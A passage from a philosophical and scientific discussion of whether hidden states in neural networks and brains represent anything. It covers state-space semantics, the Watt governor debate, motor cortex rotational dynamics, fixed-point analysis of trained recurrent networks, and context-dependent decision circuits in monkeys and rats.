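The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a more precise version of the whole-system view, called state-space semantics. It holds that a state's content depends on its position relative to the other states in the space of hidden states. In a network that recognises faces, for instance, typical male faces might occupy one region and typical female faces another, with ambiguous faces in between. Shea presents his cluster theory as a development of this idea, with a clearer account of what the vehicles are.

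In their 1992 book *Holism*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, on this view, no two systems would share any content. People differ in the number and wiring of their neurons, so a point in one person's space isn't a point in anyone else's. And if a state's content depends on its relations to all the others, two people who differ in one belief differ in all of them. Nobody could learn anything without changing the content of everything they already believed. In the porter's network, the state for Ben would change content when Dan moved in, although the network still holds Ben's pattern when he appears.

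Churchland replied that people's contents need only be similar, not identical. Fodor and Lepore answered that two states must be similar in some respect. To say that your state for orange is like mine because both lie between red and yellow, we must first identify the states for red and yellow in each of us. If we identify them by their correlation with red and yellow things, then the covariance account explains their content and the space adds little.

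Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell's comparison of colour-sorting networks, mentioned earlier, answers the first part of the objection. They gave the same samples to two networks and measured the distance between each pair of hidden states within each network. The colour samples made 196,251 pairs. They then correlated the two lists of distances. Because the comparison never matches a unit in one network with a unit in the other, the networks don't need the same number of units. (Neuroscientists make the same kind of comparison between brains and models, under the name representational similarity analysis.)

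To see why this works, compare a network that has one unit for colour (c) and one for motion (m) with the earlier network whose units had the values c + m and c − m. If two stimuli differ by Δc and Δm, their distance in the first network is √(Δc² + Δm²), and in the second it is

√((Δc + Δm)² + (Δc − Δm)²) = √2 · √(Δc² + Δm²).

Every distance in the second network is √2 times the corresponding distance in the first, so the correlation is exactly 1.

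Laakso and Cottrell's result shows that different networks can have similar spaces, but it helps less against the second part of the objection. To compare distances, Laakso and Cottrell had to match states in one network with states in the other, and they matched states that the same colour sample had produced. The matching therefore relied on a causal relation to something outside the network. All the networks also learned the same task from the same kinds of samples, whereas Fodor and Lepore were worried about people who have learned different things.

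The distances between a network's hidden states also do not determine what the network does with those states. If someone swapped the output connections for red and green, the network would output "green" for red samples, but the distances would stay the same.

### Measuring what relations leave open

A recent proposal tries to identify states without pairing them by stimulus. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, starts from the idea that a conscious state, unlike a string of bits, cannot mean different things under different decoding schemes. He suggests that relations inside the system could remove the ambiguity, and he measures what remains as

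H(I|R),

the average uncertainty, in bits, about the interpretation I once the representation R is known. If R settles the interpretation, the value is 0.

Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with ten output units, one per digit. He shuffled the output units and tried to work out which digit each one stood for from the weights leading into them. He calculated how similar the incoming weights were for every pair of output units, which gave a ten-by-ten table. He averaged the tables from five networks whose units he had identified, and compared the average with the table from a new network under all 3,628,800 possible orderings of its units. His guess was the ordering that matched the average most closely.

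This method correctly identified every output unit in ten test networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. In networks trained without dropout it identified 38%, where chance is 10%, although both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. An accuracy of 38% guarantees only that the ambiguity is at least 12% below its maximum. In a separate test, a trained decoder was substantially less accurate when it was given only one unit's similarities to the others, without the similarities among those others. So the position of one unit in the network depends on the arrangement of the rest, as a whole-system account would predict.

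With only two output units, the method did no better than chance, because similarity is symmetric and so can't distinguish one unit from the other. The latch has the same problem, since replacing h with −h and x with −x leaves its equation unchanged. The equation therefore gives no reason to take "open" rather than "shut" as the content of the upper state. If those are the only two candidates and they are equally likely, one bit of ambiguity remains.

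The results for larger networks show that relations can be very good evidence of content, but it is harder to argue that relations fix content. Lässig counts a guess as correct if it names the digit that the unit learned to respond to, so he settles what each unit represents by its relation to the images before asking whether someone could infer this from the weights. The inference also needs reference networks with known labels. Lässig replies that his decoders find structure already in the networks, rather than imposing it as a file format does. That is fair, but the decoders find only that a unit has the same place in its network as the unit for 7 has in the others, and the link to the digit 7 comes from the labels. Lässig notes that he tested only feedforward networks on a simple task, so it is an open question whether relations among the states of a recurrent network are equally informative.

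### Structural correspondence

A map represents a coastline partly because the distances between its marks are proportional to the distances between places. If hidden states represent in this way, the relations among them matter because they match relations in the world. O'Brien (1998) argues in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content* that anyone who explains thinking by the nonlinear dynamics of neural networks is committed to a theory of this kind, because those dynamics connect a network's processing so closely with the states that carry its contents. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie later developed the idea. On their view, the pattern of relations among states has to match the pattern among the things they represent, so that states for similar colours are themselves similar, for example. A single state doesn't have to resemble what it represents, so a state for red needn't be red.

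The matching relations could be in a network's activation states or in its connection weights. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, calls O'Brien and Opie's version "weight state semantics". Simms doubts that all representation works by resemblance, partly because thinkers need to keep track of particular things as they change. The latch shows why resemblance has difficulty with particular things. If a building has two identical doors, each with its own latch, both latches match the structure of both doors equally well, and only the wiring shows which latch is about which door. Simms concludes that some mental representations resemble what they represent and others don't.

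Oron Shagrir's example, in *Structural Representations and the Brain* (2012), is the circuit that holds the eyes still. The brain moves the eyes with signals that specify velocity, but the muscles need a constant signal that depends on position to keep the eyes where they end up. A circuit in the brainstem produces it by adding up the velocity signals:

h(t+1) = h(t) + v(t+1),

where v is the velocity signal at each step. The usual model is a line attractor, in which each point on the line goes with one eye position. Shagrir argues that the circuit's states are related to each other as eye positions are. If one signal moves the state twice as far along the line as another, it also moves the eyes twice as far. The match covers the processing too, because adding up the inputs in the circuit corresponds to the way an eye's velocity adds up to a change in its position.

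Content plausibly depends on the whole network here, since any imbalance in the feedback destroys the line. Suppose the circuit keeps only 99% of its value per step, and two signals of 10 degrees arrive 69 steps apart. After the second, the circuit is at about 15 degrees instead of 20, and so are the eyes, because the muscles follow the circuit. The state is accurate if it represents where the eyes are, but wrong if it represents where the signals should have put them. The structural match alone doesn't determine which of these it represents, just as correlation didn't determine whether the content was the door or the lamp.

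### Whether matches come too easily

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that science reveals only the structure of the world. He pointed out that any collection of things has any given structure, as long as it has the right number of members and there is no restriction on what counts as a relation.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara live on the first, second and third floors. Their attractors in the original network, A, B and C, are equally far apart, so nothing about them suggests an order. But one can define a relation that holds between A and B, B and C, and A and C, and call it "lower than". The attractors then match the order of the floors. One could also define relations that match the floors in reverse order or the tenants' ages. If such matches were enough for content, every network would represent everything with the right number of parts.

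The natural answer is to count only relations that affect the network. In his 2018 book, Shea requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's task. The made-up relation among the attractors fails the first condition because it doesn't affect the network's processing. If successive presses of a lift button moved the network from A to B and then to C, the order of the states would affect what the network did next and could help get the lift to the right floor.

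This gives the whole system a more defensible role than the original argument did. The network's dynamics determine which relations among its states can represent anything, which excludes most, but not all, of the easy matches. A line of states that an input moves up and down could still match eye position, temperature or the balance of a bank account. Something else has to determine which of these it represents, and the obvious candidate is a causal connection or a function.

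### Recovering a chaotic system from one variable

Uribarri and Mindlin tested for a much more demanding match in trained recurrent networks. They used the Rössler system, a standard example of chaos with three variables:

dx/dt = −y − z, dy/dt = x + ay, dz/dt = b + z(x − c).

Here a, b and c are constants. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella report that Uribarri and Mindlin trained LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain) on the values of x alone, then tested whether the paths of the hidden states had the same topology as those of the full system. A chaotic attractor contains many closed loops, and the linking number of two loops is the number of times one winds around the other. Bending or stretching the loops doesn't change this number, but passing one through the other would. In 94% of the successfully trained networks, the loops had the correct organisation.

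It makes sense that networks do this, because the same value of x can occur with different values of y and z, and x then behaves differently. A network that predicts several steps ahead therefore needs a different hidden state for each case. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella give a formal version of this constraint. Their main theorems concern contracting networks and regular inputs such as rotations, so they don't cover the Rössler system.

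The result is a good reply to the objection that matches are too easy to find, because this match could have failed and did fail in 6% of the networks. Those networks had significantly higher prediction errors. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete found a related pattern in transformers and state-space models (recurrent networks like Mamba). O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella report that measures of how well these models reconstructed a partly hidden system accounted for about 76% of the variation in how well they predicted it (test R² = 0.76).

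Both findings are correlations across networks, so they don't show that damaging a particular network's structure would worsen its predictions. The 94% also applies only to networks that had already learned to predict well. Still, the findings make it plausible that the match helps explain the networks' success, which would not be plausible for a match invented afterwards.

Even so, the match doesn't settle what the hidden states are about. Suppose engineers build an electronic circuit whose voltages obey the Rössler equations, and train a second LSTM on one of the voltages. If the training data are the same and both LSTMs start with the same weights, they will learn the same weights and pass through the same hidden states. One network then tracks a simulation and the other a circuit, but the relations among their hidden states are identical.

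## The claim that dynamical explanation needs no content

We can predict what either LSTM in the last example will do next with the same equations, without considering what the network is tracking. Some dynamical theorists conclude from cases like this that explaining a system's behaviour doesn't require saying what its states are about.

This claim conflicts with the whole-system view, although both emphasise dynamics. According to the whole-system view, a network's dynamics determine what its states are about, which implies that the states have content. The claim here is that content explains nothing further once we have described the dynamics.

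The claim that dynamical explanation needs no content doesn't imply the stronger claim that the states have no content at all. Astronomers can explain a planet's orbit without mentioning its colour, even though it has one.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the best-known argument in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His example is the device James Watt used to keep steam engines at a constant speed. The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which tends to speed up or slow down as the load and the steam pressure change. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens.

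Let θ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, and Ω the spindle's speed. The standard equation for the arms is

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures friction. The engine's speed therefore determines how the arms accelerate, not where they are. Meanwhile, their angle sets the valve, which affects how the engine accelerates.

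At a steady speed, the arms come to rest where cos θ = g/(lΩ²). Arms 30 centimetres long rest at about 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, 45° at 65 turns and 53° at 70. Below about 55 turns, they hang straight down. If the load suddenly drops and the spindle jumps from 60 to 70 turns, the arms rise through 45°, the resting angle for 65 turns, when the spindle is already turning at 70.

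Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computational governor. It would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the valve, make the adjustment and start again. Such a device would contain a symbol for the speed. It is tempting to say that the arm angle plays the same role in Watt's governor, but van Gelder gave four reasons for denying it:

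1. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion has no explanatory use here.
2. A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other.
3. There isn't even a proper correlation, because the angle lags behind the speed except when the engine is steady.
4. Angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too complex for the ordinary concept of representation.

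He considered the fourth reason the deepest.

### Bechtel's reply

Van Gelder accepted that a representation is, roughly, a state that stands in for something else and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it. The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argues that the angle of the governor's arms meets this description. The speed of a flywheel cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to convert the speed into something that could. The valve mechanism uses the angle as a stand-in for the speed. Bechtel thinks explanations of the governor leave out the word "representation" only because the device is so simple that most people see the connection at once.

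He agrees that correlation isn't enough, and says that the valve's use of the angle supplies what is missing. A representation can lag, and so be partly wrong, but still be a representation. When the arms pass through 45° at 70 turns, they briefly misrepresent the speed. He also sees no reason why something cannot stand in for a thing that it affects.

These replies to the third and fourth reasons are convincing. The angle still correlates with the speed despite the lag, although the lag raises the question of whether the angle is about the present speed or a slightly earlier one. The loop consists of two separate causal links, one through the spindle and one through the valve. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models*, for example, models the governor in a framework designed for causal relations that unfold over time.

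Van Gelder's first reason is harder to answer. The philosopher Anthony Chemero asked what a representational description of the governor adds once we have a dynamical one. The equations give the arms' angle at every speed and the length of the lag. They also explain why some governors "hunt", meaning the arms keep overshooting and the engine repeatedly surges and slows. We can't predict any of this from the fact that the angle stands in for the speed.

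A defender of content could say that content explains failures. Suppose the belt between flywheel and spindle slips, and the spindle turns 10% too slowly. The arms hang too low, the valve opens too far, and the engine runs up to 11% too fast. We might naturally say that the arms now misrepresent the engine's speed, but an engineer could find the fault just as easily by noticing that the spindle no longer keeps up with the flywheel. This counts as a failure because the device isn't doing what Watt wanted it to do, and we can say what he wanted without attributing content to the arms.

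So the angle probably does represent the speed in Bechtel's sense, but this tells us little about the governor that we didn't already know. His sense is also undemanding. When he discusses how cells produce energy by fermentation, he says that the availability of a molecule called ADP carries the information that the cell needs more energy. The cell uses that information to keep fermentation going, so ADP plausibly counts as a representation too. If so, the claim that thinking involves representations is true, but it doesn't distinguish thinking from fermentation in yeast.

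Van Gelder and Bechtel disagree less than their argument over the governor suggests. Van Gelder and Robert Port wrote in 1995 that states, attractors and trajectories can all serve as representations, although the rules of a dynamical model apply to numbers, not representations. Bechtel welcomes these as new formats for representation, and he defends only simple representations of the kind found in the governor or a frog's retina. Keijzer objects to treating the matter as closed, arguing that the dispute over representation is central to the shift from traditional to dynamical cognitive science.

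### What a neuron in motor cortex encodes

The same dispute arose in neuroscience over the motor cortex, a region of the brain that helps control movement. For decades researchers looked for the features of a movement that individual neurons there encode. Favela (2020), in *The dynamical renaissance in neuroscience*, gives the general form of this approach, following a 2013 review by Krishna Shenoy and colleagues:

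rₙ(t) = fₙ(param₁(t), param₂(t), …).

A neuron's firing rate is a function of parameters such as the hand's direction, its speed or the torque at the elbow. A neuron that fires most when the hand moves left is "tuned" to leftward movement. This is in effect a covariance account applied to one neuron at a time. Researchers disagreed about which parameters the neurons encode, partly because so many of these parameters vary together.

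In *Are Movement Parameters Recognizably Coded in the Activity of Single Neurons?* (1992), Eberhard Fetz questioned the search for such codes. He argued that experimenters tended to select neurons with an obvious relation to the task and ignore the rest. He also drew on recurrent networks trained to simulate simple motor tasks, whose connections, unlike a brain's, are fully known. The hidden units that drove the output responded in many different ways, and units with no simple relation to the movement still contributed to it. Fetz suggested that looking for explicit codes might distract researchers from mechanisms that work without literal representations.

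A single unit's correlation with a muscle's force can be misleading. Suppose the force is the sum of two units' activity, measured relative to their resting levels. If the first unit's activity is three times the force and the second's is minus twice the force, the two add up to the force. The second unit is most active when the force is lowest, so someone who recorded only that unit would probably conclude that it relaxes the muscle, even though any extra activity in it increases the force.

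This argues strongly against inferring a unit's role from its correlations, but less strongly against representation, because the two units together still specify the force exactly.

### Preparation as a starting state

Shenoy, Mark Churchland and their colleagues proposed a different way to think about the motor cortex. They treat it as a system that generates patterns of activity to drive the muscles:

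τ dr/dt = h(r(t)) + u(t), m(t) = G[r(t)].

Now r is the activity of the whole population, h describes the effect of the local circuit, and u is input from elsewhere. The constant τ sets how quickly activity changes, and G stands for the pathways that turn cortical activity into muscle activity, m. On this view, activity during preparation doesn't have to encode the direction or speed of the coming movement. Its function is to put the population in a state from which the circuit's dynamics will produce the right movement.

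A system with two variables shows how this could work. Let

dx/dt = −ωy, dy/dt = ωx.

The state then moves in a circle at a constant rate ω. Suppose x drives a muscle once the movement begins. If the state starts at (1, 0), the drive to the muscle is cos ωt, which starts at its maximum and falls. If the state starts at (0, 1), the drive is −sin ωt, which starts at zero and then becomes negative. So the same rule produces different commands from different starting states.

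Churchland and colleagues tested this idea in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching* (2012), which reported the rotating activity mentioned earlier. They recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys in an instructed-delay task, in which a target shows the animal where to reach but it must wait for a signal before moving. The researchers reduced the recordings to six dimensions, each a weighted combination of the neurons' activity. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the one above, restricted to rotations, and used it to find the two dimensions in which the activity rotated most clearly.

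According to Favela, the activity rotated in the same direction whichever reach the monkey made. The rotation followed from the preparatory state, and its path did not match the path of the arm. Favela also says the different reaches followed from statistically the same preparatory state. This claim would be hard to reconcile with the theory, because identical starting states with identical inputs would produce identical muscle activity. Churchland and colleagues reported that the size and phase of the oscillation followed from the preparatory state, which makes sense only if that state varies between reaches.

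### Rotations without recurrence

Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues challenged the result in *Analysis of Neuronal Ensemble Activity Reveals the Pitfalls and Shortcomings of Rotation Dynamics* (2019). They reanalysed the monkey data and simulated simple neural responses. Rotations appeared whenever the neurons reached their peak firing in the same order across conditions. The simulations didn't need any realistic features of the motor cortex to produce them.

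The mathematics is simple. Suppose a timer controls eight lamps, which brighten and dim one after another. The brightness of lamp k, relative to its average, is

cos(ωt − 2πk/8) = cos ωt · cos(2πk/8) + sin ωt · sin(2πk/8).

The factors containing k don't change over time, so the point that represents the eight brightness values stays in a single plane and travels around a circle, even though no lamp affects any other. A rotation in a population of neurons is therefore not enough to show that the neurons' connections produce it.

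Michaels, Dann and Scherberger had partly addressed this problem three years earlier in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning* (2016). They simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity. When they gave the neurons different delays, the population's activity rotated, as expected from the example of the lamps. They then reassigned each neuron's responses to different reaches, separately for each neuron, while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations in the tuned simulation didn't depend on the original matching of responses to reaches, but those in the motor cortex and in a dynamical model did.

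They also built a recurrent network in which both tuning and rotations emerged. This suggests that the two original positions were compatible. A neuron can be tuned to velocity because it belongs to a recurrent circuit that generates the movement, so finding the tuning doesn't show that the circuit uses the neuron as a signal of velocity.

It is less clear where the recurrence is. In *Rotational Dynamics in Motor Cortex Are Consistent with a Feedback Controller*, Kalidindi and colleagues (2021) trained networks to control a simulated arm that sent sensory feedback to the network. The rotations appeared even in networks without recurrent connections. They also appeared in monkeys' somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the position of the body. So the loop may run partly through the arm, much as the governor's loop runs through the engine. This fits van Gelder's emphasis on systems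 that continuously affect each other, but it makes the rotations weaker evidence about the motor cortex's own circuit.

### Populations with and without representations

Favela concludes from the work on reaching that neuroscientists can explain at least some core phenomena without representations. He wants researchers to stop assuming that representations are always necessary, not to eliminate them from neuroscience or even from the study of movement. This is a version of the modest claim, and the evidence from motor cortex supports it fairly well. The equation for r has no term for the content of a state, but it can still explain why a certain preparatory state leads to a certain pattern of muscle activity.

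One of his reasons is less persuasive. He stresses that the rotation in state space doesn't resemble the arm's movement, so the population doesn't code for rotational movements. That is true, but a state can represent a movement without resembling it. The preparatory state differs between reaches, and this difference partly explains why the monkey reaches the correct target. On Shea's account, a correlation that explains success in this way can be enough for content.

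A dynamical theorist could compare the preparatory state to a drawn bow. How far the archer pulls the string, and in which direction, determines where the arrow lands, but few people would say the bow represents the target. The comparison suits a reach that begins at once better than one that follows a delay. In the version of the task Favela describes, the participant must move to where the target *was*, so something has to preserve that location until the signal to move.

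David Barack and John Krakauer defend representation at the level of neural populations in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021). They contrast two views, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington and the physicist John Hopfield. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition by the connections and signals between particular neurons. The Hopfieldian view explains it by movement within, or transformations between, representational spaces that whole populations implement. Barack and Krakauer prefer the Hopfieldian view and treat the identity and wiring of particular neurons as secondary.

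Barack and Krakauer separate the question of whether neural activity represents from the question of whether the relevant unit is the single neuron or the population. The debate about reaching tends to combine the two. Favela associates representation mainly with tuned single neurons and dynamics with populations, although he acknowledges that some work, including Schöner's, is both dynamical and representational. Barack and Krakauer could accept Fetz's criticism of single-unit codes and most of the dynamical analysis while keeping representation. Burnston's condition for distinct vehicles in mixed populations suggests a similar conclusion.

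Studying populations doesn't by itself settle whether their states have content. Barack and Krakauer define cognition as computation over meaningful representations, so anything they count as cognitive involves representation by definition. A dynamical theorist can use the same space and trajectories without calling the space representational. To justify the label, one needs an explanation that the trajectories alone don't give.

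### Acting on what is absent

The best place to look for such an explanation is in tasks that involve absent things. The governor works only while it remains in contact with the engine. If its belt snaps, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine races. In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that some problems are "representation-hungry" because they don't allow contact with the things they concern. A person planning next week's journey, for example, cannot rely on a signal from next week's traffic.

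If a state persists after its cause has ended, that alone doesn't show that the state represents the cause. A wind-up toy keeps moving after the child has let go of the key, and we can explain why without saying that the toy represents the child. Similarly, the latch keeps the lamp lit after the pulse from the door has ended. In both cases, an earlier cause has left a lasting state, which has further effects.

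The case for content is stronger when the same state guides different actions. Suppose a monkey sees fruit behind a rock and then loses sight of it. It might reach over the rock, walk around it or wait until a rival has left. Each action requires different muscle activity, so a dynamical model would describe a different trajectory for each. All three are appropriate because of the fruit's location. A theorist could include that location as a coordinate of the state space, but would then find it hard to deny that the monkey's state is about where the fruit is.

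An explanation modelled on the governor has even more trouble with things that never happen. Someone who considers two routes and rejects one because the bridge might be flooded is responding to a flood that may never occur. There is no present flood for the person's brain to interact with, and that bridge may never have flooded before. A simple covariance account also has trouble here, because the state cannot correlate with an event that doesn't take place. So the example supports the claim that the explanation needs content, but not the claim that covariance determines that content.

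Clark and Toribio add cases in which things that call for the same response have little in common physically. A burglar looking for valuables may take a painting, a watch and a sheet of stamps, but no single pattern of light or sound distinguishes valuable things from others. Bechtel thinks higher-level representations are likely to be found in planning and decisions about absent things, but that many tasks that seem to require such representations may not need them.

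## What dynamical analysis of trained networks has found

The latch and the governor have so few variables that anyone can work out their behaviour by hand. A trained recurrent network may have hundreds of units and tens of thousands of weights, and nobody can locate its attractors by looking at the weights. Fixed-point analysis is the standard way to find them. It has led to some well-known claims about what hidden states carry, such as that a network's activity moves along a line representing "evidence so far" or "sentiment". Such labels could come from the dynamics, from correlations with the input or from the task, and the source differs between studies.

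### Fixed-point analysis

David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out the method in 2013. The investigator holds the input x constant, often at zero, and defines

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖².

The quantity q is half the squared distance between a state and the state that follows it, so it is 0 at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The investigator takes many states that the network visited during its task and uses gradient descent to lower q from each of them, changing the state h but not the weights. The descent ends at a fixed point if q reaches 0, or at a slow point, where activity changes slowly, if q settles at a small positive value.

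For the latch with no input, q(h) = ½(tanh(2h) − h)². A search that starts at 0.6 ends at the upper state, 0.9575. A search that starts at 0.3 ends at 0, although the latch itself would climb from 0.3 to the upper state. The search can therefore find unstable fixed points, which often mark the boundaries between basins and would almost never be seen by running the network.

Slow points also affect how a network behaves. Under a constant input of 0.6, the latch no longer has a lower attractor, but q still has a small minimum at about −0.74, where the latch moves by only 0.034 per step. This slow movement is why the latch took twelve steps to cross zero in the earlier example.

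The next step is to compute the matrix of local derivatives, or Jacobian, at each solution:

J(i,j) = ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ.

Each entry gives the effect of a small change in unit j on unit i one step later. Near a fixed point, a small displacement δ follows δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t). An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor. If the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, disturbances in that direction die away. If it is larger than 1, they grow. If it is 1, they persist, so the network can store something in that direction. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state rotates. At an attracting fixed point, all the eigenvalues are normally below 1 in size, and at a saddle some are above and some below. (In continuous time, the dividing line is a real part of 0 instead of a size of 1.)

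The latch has one unit, so its Jacobian is the slope given earlier, 2 at the origin and about 0.17 at the two stable states. For the pair of units that each adopt the average of their values, every entry of J is ½. Its eigenvalues are 1 in the direction (1, 1) and 0 in the direction (1, −1). The pair's average therefore persists while any difference between its units disappears, as expected of a line attractor.

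These results hold only near the fixed point. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this limit with an oscillator that has three fixed points and large loops around them. In the latch, the derivative at the origin implies that a value of 0.1 will double at every step and reach 1.6 after four steps, but the value actually reaches 0.85 and then levels off.

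### Ignoring a signal that is present

In the most influential use of the method, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*) studied the colour-or-motion task. They recorded 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit responses from two monkeys, mostly in separate sessions, and combined them into one population. They reduced the data to twelve dimensions and used linear regression to find the directions that tracked the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the context.

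One hypothesis was that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature in sensory areas, before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues found no evidence for this. When a monkey was judging colour, the strength of the motion still moved the activity along the motion axis. (The colour result is less clear, because in one monkey the colour and choice directions largely overlapped.)

To see how a circuit could receive a signal without it affecting the choice, Mante et al. (2013) trained a recurrent network on a task in which context determined which input was relevant, then analysed the network's fixed points. In each context, these formed an approximate line attractor running from one choice to the other. A pulse of relevant input moved the state along the line, where it stayed, so its position reflected the accumulated evidence. A pulse of irrelevant input pushed the state off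 the line, but it then returned close to its starting point. How far a pulse ultimately moves the state along the line depends on what they called the selection vector.

Three units are enough to show how this works:

E(t+1) = E(t) + aM(t) + bC(t)

M(t+1) = motion input, C(t+1) = colour input.

In the motion context a = 1 and b = 0, and in the colour context a = 0 and b = 1. When the inputs stop, M and C return to 0 and E keeps its value, so the states with M = C = 0 form a line attractor. With the units in the order E, M, C, the first row of the Jacobian is (1, a, b) and the other rows are zero. The selection vector is the left eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, s = (1, a, b). A pulse that pushes the state by i eventually moves it s · i along the line. A motion pulse, i = (0, 1, 0), therefore moves the state by 1 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context. Unit M responds equally in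 both contexts, as the monkeys' neurons seemed to.

The labels in this study have different sources. The motion axis is called "motion" because activity along it correlated with the motion that the experimenters had put on the screen. The line attractor's label, "evidence so far", comes partly from the dynamics, which show that the network adds something up and keeps the total. The same three equations could add up deposits in one of two currencies, so the claim that the total is evidence about dots depends on what the researchers connected to the inputs and what they trained the output to report.

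### Rats with different solutions

A network could ignore the motion in other ways. M could stop responding to it in the colour context, or the motion signal could go straight to E and be blocked there. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed that any solution with a line attractor pointing the same way in both contexts is a combination of three components. To solve the task, a pulse must move the state further when it is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference is

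Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī,

where Δ means the relevant context minus the irrelevant one, and a bar means the average of the two. The first term comes from changes in the input and the second from changes in the recurrent dynamics. Splitting the first into changes along the line and changes at right angles to it gives three components.

| Component | In the three-unit network | When contexts start to differ in E |
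|---|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | M responds, but a drops from 1 to 0 | One step after the pulse |
| Indirect input modulation | M stops responding to motion | One step after the pulse |
| Direct input modulation | Motion reaches E directly, but only in the motion context | Immediately |

Both terms of the equation can contribute at once. If M's response and the weight a both halve in the colour context, a motion pulse moves E by 1 when motion is relevant and by 0.25 when it is irrelevant. Each term then contributes 0.375 to the difference of 0.75.

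Pagan and colleagues trained rats on an auditory version of the task. In each trial a rat heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed clicks, each from the left or right and at a high or low pitch. In one context it had to turn towards the side with more clicks, and in the other it had to ignore the side and respond to the more common pitch. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. As in the monkeys, activity in the frontal cortex still carried information about the irrelevant feature.

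They also trained 1,000 artificial networks, most of which relied mainly on selection vector modulation, as Mante and colleagues' network had. But they could build networks with any mixture of the three components, and all of these produced average trajectories that resembled the recordings. Similarly, *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* reports that the usual analysis of neural dynamics cannot tell the main candidate mechanisms apart. So the match between a trained network and a monkey's brain was weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it had seemed.

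The response to individual clicks helps to separate the three components. With direct input modulation, responses in the two contexts differ as soon as a click arrives, while with the other two components the difference builds up gradually. Pagan and colleagues found that the seven rats varied widely in this respect, although all did the task well. Some rats also handled side and pitch differently.

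The theory also predicts that if the difference between contexts takes time to build up, context should have little influence on how much weight a rat gives to a click just before it decides. If the difference is immediate, context should influence late clicks as much as early ones. The neural and behavioural measures were correlated as predicted (r = −0.73), even though the researchers calculated them from different clicks. This is good support for the theory, although it comes from only fourteen data points, two per rat.

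The rats are a real example of what the two latches with different feedback weights illustrated. Two rats might both have a state that tracks how many more clicks have come from the left than from the right, even though their circuits separate side from pitch differently. We can naturally describe the rats as tracking the same thing in different ways because the label for what they track comes from the task.

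### A small circuit inside a large one

Another way to analyse a network is to look for a smaller one inside it. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, model the activity y of many neurons as y = Qx, where x is the activity of a circuit with only a few nodes and Q spreads each node's activity over the population. The nodes follow

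dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u),

where u is the task's input, w_rec and w_in are the recurrent and input weights, and f replaces negative values with 0. The model must fit the recorded activity and also perform the task.

For the colour-or-motion task, Langdon and Engel used a circuit of eight nodes: two for context, two for colours, two for directions of motion and two for choices. When they fitted it to a trained network of 50 units, it accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity. In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the feature that was irrelevant in that context, and each sensory node excited the correct choice. They inferred these connections from the large network's activity alone, but found a close match in its weights (r = 0.89). Changing those connections in the large network also affected its choices as the small circuit predicted.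 They found some form of inhibition of the irrelevant feature in all 200 networks they trained.

Langdon and Engel then fitted the model to Mante and colleagues' recordings and found that the monkeys' irrelevant signals were suppressed too. The data also contain the original pattern, which seems to contradict this one. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between the model's nodes, the fit found directions in which the irrelevant signal remained strong. The suppressed version is more likely to be the one that matters for behaviour, because the suppression was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The circuit's eight dimensions accounted for only 11% of the total variance in one monkey and 7% in the other, so most of the activity represented something else or nothing in the task.

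In the artificial network, a linear decoder also found a strong motion signal in the colour context, but pushing the activity in the decoder's direction barely changed the network's choices. On Shea's account, a signal can have content even if the network doesn't use it on some trials, as he says of colour on motion trials. But the signal along the decoder's direction seems to have little effect even when motion is relevant, so his account gives little reason to say that it represents motion, however well it correlates with motion.

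Langdon and Engel identify each of the eight nodes by the input it receives or the output it drives, so a node is a "motion" node before the fitting starts. The fitting can reveal only how the nodes affect one another. To check that it does, they shuffled the neural responses across trials and fitted the model again. The resulting circuits could still do the task, but their connections were more varied, so the real activity constrains the connections more than the task alone does.

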